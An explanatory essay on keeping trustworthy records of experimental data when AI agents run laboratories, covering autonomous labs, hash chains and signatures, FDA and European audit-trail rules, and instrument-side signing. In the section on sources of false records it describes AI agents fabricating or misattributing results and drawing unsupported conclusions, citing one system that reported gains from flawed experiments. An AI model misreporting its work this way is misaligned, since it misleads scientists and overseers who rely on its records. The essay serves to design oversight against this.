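# Chains of custody for experimental data in laboratories run by AI

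## What a chain of custody is, and what changes when AI runs the laboratory

A chain of custody is the documented sequence of steps that links a physical sample to a claim about it, including who or what handled each step. The phrase comes from the courts, where a prosecutor has to account for a blood sample from the moment the police collect it until a jury hears the result. Scientific laboratories need something similar because a reader who was not in the room cannot tell from a published measurement alone whether an experiment produced it, or which experiment did.

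For most of the history of experimental science, people filled that gap. Somebody mixed the solution, stood at the instrument and wrote in the notebook. The notebooks were often bad, but a sceptical colleague could ask the person who had done the work. An autonomous laboratory, in which software chooses and carries out successive experiments with little or no human action between them, may have no human witness. The software is now often an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to control instruments, run analyses and write the records of both. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, describes campaigns that generate data "that humans never inspect". It concludes that provenance, the recorded origin of a data item and the steps that produced it, used to be bookkeeping and is now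 a precondition for believing the result.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

The idea of a laboratory run by AI predates today's language models. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them and ran those experiments itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Later systems work in much the same cycle. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Software translates a goal into laboratory operations, robots and instruments carry them out, the system collects the measurements, and the software uses them to decide what to do next.

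King's second robot, Eve, began as a drug-screening machine and is now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) connected it to language models. Pattern-mining software draws hypotheses about yeast from a database of about 60,000 facts, and a language model designs an experiment to test each chosen hypothesis. Robots then grow the cells for 20 hours, and a mass spectrometer measures what has accumulated inside them. One of the system's findings was that glutamate slows the growth of yeast treated with the compound spermine. People still prepared the stock solutions and long-term reference samples, occasionally moved plates, carried scripts and data between machines that were not networked, and reviewed every proposed experiment for safety. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates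 new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) quotes King on the larger jobs he thinks people must keep, such as setting research priorities and ethical oversight.

At the Institute of Science Tokyo, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) handed more of the research to AI. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, separate agents served as proposers, a principal investigator, a computational researcher, an experimentalist, a manager and referees. The principal-investigator agent rejected 75 proposals before choosing to ask how many calibration measurements are needed to predict how a collection of quantum spins in diamond responds to a sequence of microwave pulses. The agent proved that the answer for sequences of up to L pulses is exactly L² + 1, provided each spin's errors stay constant during the sequence. The experimentalist agent then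 tested the prediction for three pulses on a real diamond. In July, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had written that no agent had yet made and experimentally confirmed a new discovery from end to end; the quantum-spin paper appeared at the end of October. Human researchers assembled the apparatus, described it to the agents, and set the limits on voltage and power that a separate safety agent enforced.

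Robots in the A-Lab at Berkeley mix, bake and X-ray powders through the night in search of new materials, working roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, written for Scientific American, that the work stops when a rack jams or a sample spills. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, and can log in from bed to look through the laboratory's cameras.

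Other groups keep people more closely involved. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's agents design molecules and test them on a liquid-handling robot, but scientists check the plans and supervise the machine, and the system keeps video and action logs of each run. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose measurements and interpret the spectra within limits that people set for the campaign, and required authorization for any operation that would change the laboratory's state.

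People still supply the materials, set the limits and clear the jams, but they write things down less and less. In NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, says it was a "really, really wild moment" when she first saw a notebook entry that the model had written. In the quantum-spin laboratory, the experimentalist agent wrote the control software, ran the measurements, kept the logs and reported the results to the other agents.

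### One measurement through the five links

The result of the quantum-spin experiment was a single number, and Mansouri and colleagues describe its history in enough detail to trace it. The experiment measured 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, where a shot is one round of microwave pulses and laser light lasting about 52 microseconds. The agents' law had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and two rival rules had predicted zero. The chain from the diamond to that comparison has five links: sample, instrument run, raw file, extracted number and published claim.

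The sample was a piece of diamond three millimetres square and half a millimetre thick. It contained a few nitrogen-vacancy centres per million atoms, defects whose spin state affects how brightly they glow. A list of photon counts doesn't identify the crystal that produced them. That hardly matters with one diamond in one microscope, but identifying samples matters a good deal in Eve's laboratory, where people mix the stock solutions. If someone fills a bottle with the wrong compound, every later record will describe the wrong experiment accurately, even though the robot dispenses the compound perfectly and the spectrometer measures the cells correctly. Tracking samples is harder still in materials laboratories, because films, bulk pieces and powders all need different handling. NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, a project page that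 the US standards agency last updated in September 2025, lists sample management among the standards its staff were still working on.

The first instrument run met all ten accuracy criteria that the agents had fixed in advance, and it would have passed if the protocol had not also included control measurements. Those controls failed, and the experimentalist agent traced the failure to a drifting signal. The signal had risen 7.6% over the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, just as a member of the laboratory switched on the room lights. The principal-investigator agent ruled the run inconclusive.

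Gaps in a log are another hazard at this link. In *Self-Building Labs*, the project page of a Toronto system, Bai, Zhao and colleagues plot the temperature of an incubator set to 60 °C and mark the periods for which they have no log. A smooth line through the gaps would look better, but it would hide the missing data from readers. The order of events can also be uncertain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the order in which a controller receives messages from two devices does not establish which device acted first. Their proposed log, which they have yet to validate end to end, therefore stores each device's own time along with the offset and drift of its clock.

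Raw data are the first recorded output of an instrument, before anyone selects, corrects or analyses it. In the quantum-spin laboratory, the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument computer, and the principal-investigator and computational-researcher agents judged the experiment from written reports. Those two agents were therefore unlikely to notice if a report differed from the counts, though Mansouri, who is human, also analysed the data. Eve's operators moved some data between machines by hand, and a file moved this way can end up in the wrong folder with a name that looks correct. At the largest facilities, detectors produce data too fast to store it all before analysis, so software at the instrument filters the stream first, and part of the raw file never exists. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that nobody can re-examine what the filter removed, and they want the record to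 include what was removed and why.

Extracting a single number from 21,600 one-second records required several choices. The analysis weighted photons from three successive time windows by 1, 0.45 and 0.10, averaged them for each pulse sequence, and combined the four test sequences into S = (−T₁ + T₂ + T₃ − T₄)/4, which cancels the common background light. The agents had fixed that formula beforehand, but a diagnostic calculation still had a bug. A number exceeded the 32 bits reserved for it, and the software returned an undefined standard error. This bug was easy to catch because the output was nonsense; one with a plausible output might remain undetected. Eve's software drops wells whose growth curves lie too far from the rest and fills in missing metabolite values with a model's estimates. Brunnsåker and colleagues disclose both steps, which are ordinary practice, but a reader who sees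 only the final figure can't tell how much of it came from the spectrometer.

The published claim comes last. Here the claim is that the measurements support the law within preset tolerances on four pulse sequences, and it is properly narrow. The agents that refereed the manuscript received neither the code nor the raw data. A claim can also be wrong even when the number behind it is correct. The A-Lab's best-known paper reported in 2023 that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, a later correction redefined "novel" as new to a prediction platform instead of new to science, and removed a compound that had leaked from the training data. Google's system came close to a mistake in a screen involving the protein myoglobin. 张 reports that the system seemed to have found better molecules, until control experiments showed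 that they did not really recognise their target.

### Hashes, signatures, chains and timestamps

The simplest cryptographic tool for detecting silent changes to a record is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches it. The widely used SHA-256 turns the single character 1 into a string that begins 6b86b273, and the character 2 into one that begins d4735e3a. Changing one digit in a file of a million readings changes the fingerprint just as completely. Anyone who kept the old fingerprint can therefore check whether the file has changed by computing a new one and comparing the two. The comparison doesn't show which digit changed, who changed it, or whether the original was right, and it can't be relied on if whoever altered the file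 could also replace the stored fingerprint.

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the key to make a code from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the secret key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. A miscalibrated balance can sign a wrong weight, and an agent with access to the key can sign a number that no instrument produced. Some engineers want to lock the key inside the instrument's hardware to keep agents from using it this way.

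Signing files one by one leaves a gap, because someone can delete a whole file and every remaining signature will still be valid. In a hash chain each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

A reader can check a toy version by hand. Let H be the remainder after dividing 31 × hᵢ₋₁ + recordᵢ by 97, and start from h₀ = 0. Suppose an instrument logs the readings 412, 398 and 405, and someone later changes the second from 398 to 388.

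| Entry | Original reading | Fingerprint | Altered reading | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 24 | 412 | 24 |
| 2 | 398 | 75 | 388 | 65 |
| 3 | 405 | 14 | 405 | 92 |

The third reading is the same, but its fingerprint has changed from 14 to 92. An outsider who had noted only the final 14 would know that something earlier in the log had changed. A forger could match the 14 by chance here, since there are only 97 possible fingerprints, but SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶. Without an outside record, the laboratory could hide the change by recomputing every fingerprint from that point on. The chain also can't reveal an experiment that nobody entered in the log, because leaving it out doesn't break the chain.

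To get a trusted timestamp, the laboratory sends a file's hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the two together. The file itself can stay private because the service needs only the hash. The timestamp is evidence that the file existed by that time, but it doesn't show when anyone took the measurement, since an old file can get a new timestamp. It also doesn't show that the laboratory timestamped only one version.

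The quantum-spin experiment shows what this leaves open. Its protocol required the agents to have their predictions "locked and hashed" before they analysed the four test sequences. According to the laboratory's own documentation, the predictions in the final run were locked after the instrument had collected all the data but before any agent had computed an average for a test sequence. The hash lets a reader check that the predictions did not change afterwards, and an outside timestamp could show that they existed by a certain time. Neither could establish that no agent had looked at the test counts first, because the counts were already on the disk. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, notes that provenance does not by itself guarantee that the recorded steps are the steps the system actually ran, and that producing the record is usually left to the agent's discretion.

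### Four sources of a false record

How much any of these tools helps depends on how the record became false. Honest error is the most common cause, and the room lights and the 32-bit overflow are both examples. Cryptography does not help with these errors, because signing a mistaken record does not correct it. Only controls, calibration or a second look will find the mistake.

Human fraud differs in that the person knows the record is false and is usually authorized to enter data. Hashes and timestamps make readings harder to change afterwards, but they don't stop that person from inventing readings before the first hash.

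An outside intruder has no such right and must break in through the network, the instrument's software or the tools an agent uses. Signatures are most effective against this kind of attacker, as long as the intruder cannot reach the keys. Agents give intruders more targets. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite national-security guidance warning that agents that discover and load unverified tools while running extend the reach of any compromised component.

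The remaining problem is misreporting by the AI agent. An agent may report a number or an experiment that never existed, which is fabrication, or attach a real number to the wrong experiment, metric or run, which is misattribution. It may also draw a conclusion that its experiments do not support. Mansouri and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an earlier AI Scientist reported performance improvements based on flawed experiments. Whether anything like intent lies behind such reports is an open question, but for custody it matters less than access. The agent has an insider's access to everything, as a dishonest employee might, but the employee normally has colleagues who handled the same sample or kept the log for the next instrument. When one agent runs the instrument, keeps the log and writes the paper, a single mistake can enter the data, the log and the paper, and all three will agree.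 Agreement between records is good evidence only when they have independent origins. The quantum-spin group split the work between agents with separate contexts, which helps with the reasoning, but the agents that judged the measurements still depended on reports from the agent that made them.

Proposed remedies fall into five broad groups. Some people want AI-run laboratories to keep the audit trails that regulators already require of drug makers, which are time-ordered logs of who or what created, changed or deleted a record. Others want the instrument to sign its data at the moment of measurement, before any agent can access the file. A less formal approach combines electronic lab notebooks with agent logs detailed enough to trace every published number back to its run. A fourth group would require laboratories to deposit their raw data where outsiders can reanalyse them. And some scientists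 have limited trust in any record and think that only repeating the experiment, or physically checking the sample, can settle whether a result is real.

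## The case for regulated audit trails

Long before AI agents ran laboratories, drug regulators had to work out how to trust laboratories they could not watch. In the early 1970s, companies that wanted to sell new drugs in the United States sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of their animal safety tests, and the agency mostly accepted them as accurate. Then FDA investigators began visiting the laboratories and comparing the reports with the notebooks. In one study by the drug maker G.D. Searle, observers had recorded the same rat as alive in week 88, dead from week 92 to week 104, alive in week 108 and dead again in week 112. Staff at Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois contractor and one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the country, had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it, and had reported results for tests that nobody had run. A jury convicted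 three of the laboratory's former officials in 1983.

The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations, published in December 1978 and effective the following June. They govern how a laboratory keeps its records and have little to do with whether a study is good science. Each study needs a written protocol and a named director who is responsible for it. Staff must record data promptly in ink, and sign and date each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the old value readable and give a reason. The laboratory must archive its raw data and specimens. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, checks the work while it is under way, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the records.

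Regulators concluded from this that an outsider can trust a record when rules fix who may write it, every later change leaves a trace, and an inspector can demand to see it. The University of South Alabama's *ALCOA PLUS Checklist*, a one-page guide for clinical researchers, ends with the trade's motto, "If it wasn't documented, it wasn't done." That puts the burden on the laboratory to show that an experiment took place, rather than on a sceptic to show that somebody invented it.

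GLP's quality assurance unit also provides the independent check that is missing when a single AI agent runs the instrument, keeps the log and writes the paper.

### What Part 11 requires

By the 1990s laboratories were replacing handwritten records with databases, where a new value can overwrite an old one without leaving a trace. The FDA responded with Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which sets the conditions under which the agency will treat an electronic record as equivalent to a paper one. The current text is in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997).

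Under Part 11, a company must validate its system, which means showing that it works accurately and consistently and can "discern invalid or altered records". Only authorized individuals may have access. The system must keep "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of what operators do to create, modify or delete a record. No change may obscure what was there before, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. If an analyst changes a purity result from 94.1% to 95.3%, an inspector ten years later should still be able to find the original figure and the time it was changed. Part 11 doesn't require the analyst to explain the change, but GLP does.

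Some of Part 11's lesser-known controls matter more for a robotic laboratory. Where appropriate, the software must enforce the permitted order of steps, so that nobody can approve a result before the test has run, and must check that data and instructions come from a valid source. The source check is the closest Part 11 comes to securing the link between the instrument run and the raw file.

A whole subpart covers signatures. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or authorship. Each signature belongs to one individual, and the company may never reassign it. Signatures that don't use biometrics need at least two components, such as a user code and a password, and the company must manage them so that using somebody else's signature would take at least two people working together.

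Regulated audit trails don't have to use cryptography. Under the FDA's Part 11, a typed user code and password can count as an electronic signature, and the rule mentions digital signature standards only for open systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control access. An ordinary audit trail is therefore a different kind of evidence from a hash chain whose last fingerprint is held by an outsider, because anyone relying on the trail has to trust the validation, the system administrator and the inspector. Some laboratories have switched their trails off. In 2003 the FDA issued guidance saying that it would use discretion in enforcing several of Part 11's requirements, including those for audit trails, while still enforcing the underlying record-keeping rules.

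The rule also has a gap that nobody had reason to notice in 1997. The audit trail must capture "operator entries and actions", but Part 11 does not define "operator". The surrounding requirements assume a person, and a company can't meet most of them for a language model. It has to check that its users have the education and training for their tasks, verify their identity before giving them a signature, and hold them accountable under written policies "in order to deter record and signature falsification".

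### ALCOA, and an entry that no person wrote

Inspectors judge a record against a checklist called ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Later versions, called ALCOA+, add complete, consistent, enduring and available. All nine attributes appear in *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), a guide from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates. GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines. The guide advises inspectors and has no legal force of its own.

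We can test this on a record from the quantum-spin laboratory in Tokyo, where the experimentalist agent linked the 2.9% jump at 11:48 to the room lights. No drug regulation applies to that laboratory, but suppose an inspector had the agent's log entry.

| Attribute | What the inspector would want to know |
|---|---|
| Legible | Can a person read the entry without the agent's own software? |
| Contemporaneous | Did the agent write it at 11:48, or later, while explaining the failed controls? |
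| Original | Is this the first record of the jump, or a summary of photon counts stored somewhere else? |
| Accurate | Did the signal rise by 2.9%, and were the lights the cause? |
| Complete | Does the log also hold the explanations that the agent tried and dropped? |
| Consistent | Does 11:48 on the agent's clock match 11:48 on the instrument's? |
| Enduring | Will the entry outlast the disk and the software account? |
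| Available | Can an outsider get it on request? |

Some of these questions are hard, but an inspector would ask a graduate student the same ones. "Attributable" is different, because the 11:48 entry could be attributed to several parties. In the University of South Alabama checklist, the term means that it should be obvious who created a record and when, and who changed it, when and why. The agent composed the words. It was running on some version of a language model that a company had trained, inside software that the researchers had set up, and under an account that somebody had opened. A member of the laboratory had flipped the switch. An audit trail would normally name only the account.

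The "who" column in an audit trail used to show both where an entry came from and who answers for it. It can't show both when an AI agent made the entry. If the agent works under a scientist's login, the trail will name a person who may not have been working at the time. If the agent has its own account, the trail will correctly separate its entries from everyone else's, but it won't name a person whom an inspector can interview, retrain or prosecute.

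European regulators have proposed an answer to the second of these. The July 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, the documentation chapter of the European manufacturing rules, makes the regulated user, meaning the company, accountable for records or raw data "produced or processed with artificial intelligence". That is sensible, since somebody has to be liable and the company chose to use the agent, but it doesn't help a reader find out where the 2.9% came from.

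### The European drafts of July 2025

The European Commission and PIC/S put Chapter 4 out for comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025, along with a revised Annex 11, on computerised systems, and a new Annex 22, on artificial intelligence. Inspectors convened by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the three texts with PIC/S. The Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presents them as a framework for bringing new technology into drug manufacture while protecting product quality and patients.

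The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11* covers audit trails in much more detail than Part 11. The trail must record who made a change, when, and the old and new values, and the software should prompt the user for a reason. The trail must stay switched on, and no user may edit it. If the software allows anyone to disable it, only an administrator who is not involved in the manufacturing work may do so, and doing so must leave an entry. Every user needs a personal account, and the draft treats a shared account with more than read-only access as a violation of data integrity. A scientist who lends a login to an agent would seem to break that rule.

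The draft also covers who should review the trail, which Part 11 does not specify. Colleagues not directly involved in the work should do it, normally before the company releases the batch. The draft acknowledges that going through every entry "may not be effective" and says reviewers should concentrate on changes that matter, starting with the reasons given for them. That is realistic for a human team's log, but it leaves more of the log unread when an agent can write more entries in a night than a reviewer reads in a month.

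The requirement that the audit trail automatically log "all manual user interactions" already looks dated. A technician typing a new value is plainly a manual interaction, but a literal reader could conclude that the trail need not record an agent sending the same value through the software's programming interface. An inspector would have a good reply, because the draft also requires that replacing a manual operation with a computerised one not reduce data integrity, but it is odd that the log's coverage of the agent has to be argued for.

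Chapter 4 could be clearer about raw data. Under the main text, each company defines which of its electronic data count as raw, but must include at least all data on which it bases quality decisions. A company might base its decision on a processed purity figure rather than the detector's first output. But the draft also calls for enough traceability to reconstruct every processing step between raw and reported data, which would be difficult without keeping that first output.

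PIC/S's *Annex 22* is the strictest of the three. It covers AI models in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they don't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Language models and other generative AI are not deterministic, and the draft concludes that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical uses, a qualified person must take responsibility for checking that their output is suitable.

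An agent that writes test records affects data integrity almost by definition, so under the draft a European drug plant could not give an AI agent the job that the experimentalist agent had in Tokyo. There is a decent reason for this restriction. If a frozen, deterministic model rejected a vial in March, an inspector can give it the same image in November and see it reject the vial again. Anyone can therefore test whether the output is attributable to that model. A language model may answer differently the second time, and then only the log can show what it did the first time.

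ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, objected that limiting the annex to static models would restrict innovation. It asked regulators to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, many other commenters also wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of banning a technology. Industry representatives repeated the request at a meeting in February 2026, and EMA (2026) recorded in the meeting notes that regulators were in "listening mode" and had no position yet.

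By the summer, the regulators were openly reconsidering. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, lists the questions the agency put to outside experts. They include how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect hallucinations and "fabricated data", and whether some critical decisions are beyond what any combination of guardrails and human oversight could adequately cover.

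Lifting the ban might change less than its opponents hope. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft's validation rules would still be a poor fit for language models. For example, a company has to show that a model's test data wasn't used in training, but buyers of commercial language models usually don't know what the training data contained. The draft also calls for the features behind each decision and, where applicable, a confidence score. A language model can supply an explanation and a probability on request, but it produces the explanation after the decision, and the probability doesn't measure whether the answer is true. This argument seems right, and it makes the dispute over the word "ban" partly irrelevant.

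Annex 22 was not final by early November 2026, and no adopted version appears to have followed by early December. Its consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February EMA said it expected a final document by the end of the year. Scilife, a software vendor, notes that the inspectors aim to hand a text to the European Commission in the fourth quarter, so adoption would come later.

### When every output looks plausible

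Two clauses of Annex 22 deal with people who check a model's work. Clause 3.3 lets a company test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a human operator who makes the decision. The company must then write the operator's responsibility into the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires the company to keep records of the operator's review. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested.

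A consultant's story suggests how that can go wrong. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 4 November 2026), by Sachin Bhandari of TrustBridge Compliance, describes a European drug company that had built an AI tool to classify deviations, or departures from approved procedure. The tool proposed a risk level based on a description of the incident and answers to a few questions from the person reporting it. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable.

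During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client sorted the classifications by site and found that every deviation from one site was rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a plant that makes sterile products, while this site did packaging. It relied on familiar words such as "sterile" and never rated an incident above medium without them, though some of the packaging incidents were high-risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

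This is one anecdote from someone who sells compliance advice, and Bhandari gives no figures for how many deviations the tool misjudged or what came of them. But the mechanism is easy to believe, and it is a reason not to put much faith in audit trails. Even a perfect trail would have accurately recorded every incident, proposed risk level, approver and time of approval. An inspector who pulled ten entries and asked the approvers to justify them would probably have been satisfied.

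Regulators can fairly answer that their draft anticipates this mistake. Annex 22 tells companies to divide a model's inputs into subgroups, for example by geographical site, and to test the model on all of them. It also tells them to monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data the model was meant for. The company would very likely have seen the problem if it had tested the tool on packaging incidents before using it for them. The review that caught the error was possible only because somebody had kept months of classifications in a form that could be sorted by site. Even so, the records looked fine until someone thought to sort them that way.

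### The Purolea letter

American regulators have applied existing rules to AI-written documents. On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Investigators who inspected the plant over three days the previous October saw insects, filth and leaves. The firm had been releasing products without testing them for microbes. It had also used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

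The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject such documents, because nobody at Purolea had properly reviewed what the AI produced. The investigators also told the owner that the firm should have validated its manufacturing process before distributing anything. According to the letter, the owner replied that the AI agent had never said this was required. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorized person in its quality unit will have to review and clear the agent's output.

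*FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that earlier FDA warning letters involving AI concerned whether the AI product was itself a medical device. The new letter concerns a company using AI to run its own operations. The FDA needed no new law to issue it, because the duty to review a document applies whether a person or an AI wrote it.

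The AI had written master production records, the templates that a plant copies and fills in for each batch. The letter contains no allegation that an AI invented a test result, and the missing microbial tests were absent, not faked. The problem was unreviewed instructions, which are two or more links in the chain away from a false measurement. A bad template is still dangerous, because staff can fill it in honestly every day and produce a complete set of records for the wrong process.

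The letter does show that regulators have powers other readers of laboratory records lack. Investigators could walk in, look at the floor and question the owner, who told them about the AI. An audit trail might not have revealed the AI's use, because if a person pastes an agent's text into a document, the trail lists the person as its author. Regulators can also enforce the rules. Under American law, a drug counts as adulterated if the methods used to make it break the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The FDA can seek to have such products seized, ask a court for an injunction and withhold approval of new applications.

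Inspection also covers the physical sample, the link in the chain of custody that software handles worst. The same letter faults Purolea for failing to test the identity of its incoming ingredients and for relying on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. No audit trail can show whether a bottle's contents match its label, but the manufacturing rules require someone to test them.

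### Laboratories outside the rules

These rules apply to a small part of science. Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require and those that companies submit to the agency under the main drug and public health laws. It creates no general duty to keep records. GLP covers safety studies meant to support an application to the regulator and expressly excludes basic exploratory work to find out whether a substance has any potential use. The European drafts of Annex 11 and Annex 22 apply to manufacturing medicines.

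Most autonomous laboratories do work that these rules do not cover. Publishing a finding about yeast, a new inorganic powder or a pulse sequence for spins in diamond does not require an application to the FDA. Even in drug discovery, an AI agent can screen thousands of molecules and discard nearly all of them before GLP applies. Once a surviving molecule enters formal safety testing, the rules apply to the new tests but not to the screening data that made the molecule look promising.

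A university laboratory that can afford compliant software could still easily buy it and switch on the audit trail. The PIC/S guide says that many of its principles apply beyond manufacturing and distribution, though this refers to other parts of the regulated pharmaceutical and healthcare industry. The laboratory would get a log of who changed what, but no law would require it to appoint an independent quality unit or keep its administrators out of the experiments, and no inspector would have the right to read the log. Industrial Bio-Test also kept records, but they became evidence against it only after FDA investigators compared them with its reports.

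## The case for signing data at the instrument

When a laboratory is under suspicion, an audit trail that outsiders may not inspect proves little, however detailed it is, because the people and software that might falsify the record also control the computer that stores it. Advocates of signing at the instrument want readers to be able to check a measurement without trusting that computer. They propose that the instrument sign each result, using a key the laboratory cannot copy, before any person or AI agent can access the file.

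Arms-control engineers faced this problem during the Cold War. A country that suspects another of testing nuclear weapons may want to place a seismometer on the other's soil, where the host has access to the cables. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) asks how a host and a monitor who each presume the other is deceitful could both trust such a system. Simmons wrote that, after nearly two decades of development, "a complete technical solution is in hand". But the solution assumes that the measuring system itself is sound and that deception can enter only afterwards, through forged, altered or re-sent messages, which is a lot to assume about a laboratory.

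*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, also from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends public-key signatures for a treaty with many members. If the sensor and the checker shared a secret key instead, anyone able to check a message could also forge one, so a country that found a violation could not prove it to the others. Laboratories have a similar need, because a journal, a regulator and a rival group may all want to check the same file. In slides on a later family of monitoring sensors, Sandia National Laboratories (2019) added two precautions. Each message carries a counter that rises every time, so a deleted message leaves a gap, and the sensor sits in an enclosure that destroys the signing key when it detects tampering.

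The case for signing data at the instrument is stronger when an AI agent runs the laboratory. *Toward a Hardware/Software Co-Design Framework*, a project page from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists causes that can corrupt scientific data without a trace, including software bugs, user error and disgruntled employees. An AI agent with an insider's access is another. If the instrument signs the data before the agent receives it, an agent that reports an experiment that never happened will have no signed file to match. If the agent attaches a real number to the wrong run, its report will conflict with a signed file, though someone still has to compare the two.

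### The parts of a signing system

A hardware security module is a chip or separate device that stores a secret key and signs data without releasing the key. Someone who takes over the computer connected to it can request signatures but cannot copy the key to sign data elsewhere. Security still depends heavily on what can send data to the module. The module must also withstand attacks on its hardware, and some camera makers' signing schemes have already failed.

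A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, compares it to a "safe room". The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so even the computer's administrator should be unable to read or alter a program while it runs. Older TEEs protect only software written or adapted for them. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so existing programs can run there unchanged.

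Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. When the protected software starts, the hardware computes the software's hash and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified. A reader compares this hash with that of the program they expected. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes how data-centre chips already use attestation to show outsiders that they are genuine and up to date. Attestation identifies the program without checking its quality, so the quantum-spin laboratory's diagnostic code could have passed despite its 32-bit bug.

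A data diode is a connection that carries data in only one direction. In a hardware version, the sending side may have a transmitter and no receiver. An instrument behind a diode can send its results out, but nobody can use the same connection to send altered files back in. An autonomous laboratory can't put an instrument entirely behind a diode, because the agent has to tell the instrument what to measure next. The laboratory needs a separate connection for commands and must protect it by other means.

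A public transparency log is a list that anyone can read and from which nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Its operator regularly publishes a hash of the whole list, and outsiders who kept an earlier hash can check that all the entries it covered are still there. Web browsers use such logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. Logs are attractive for laboratories because they can expose missing experiments, which a hash chain alone cannot do. In *Verifiable science on modified PCR machine*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter suggested that an instrument should refuse to produce a result until the experimenter had entered the sample's label in a third party's log. A laboratory that registered twelve samples and published nine would then have to explain the other three.

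### A PCR machine that signs its results

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling a sample. A real-time PCR machine also measures how brightly the sample glows as the copies accumulate. The earlier the glow passes a threshold, the more of that DNA the sample contained at the start. In early 2025, Clement Heyd and Arbion Halili modified one of these machines, a ThermoFisher Scientific 7500 Fast, to sign its results. The design is on GitHub in ClemHeyd's *Verifiable Science on Modified PCR Machine*.

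The 7500 Fast works only with a Windows XP program that relies on proprietary drivers. Rewriting the firmware might have damaged the temperature control or optics of a $25,000 instrument, so Heyd and Halili left the vendor's program unchanged and isolated it in a virtual machine.

An operator connects from another computer and sees the usual ThermoFisher screens. Windows runs inside the virtual machine without network access. The operator cannot install anything, and Windows returns to the same clean state at every start. Results leave through a virtual serial port that acts as a software data diode, carrying data only outwards. A program on the host computer signs each file as soon as it arrives and stores it in a directory where the system can add files but nobody can change or delete them. Readers collect the file and its signature through a read-only account and use the machine's public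 key to check them. Resin seals cover the connections and access points, so anyone who opens the machine or feeds it a false signal should leave visible damage.

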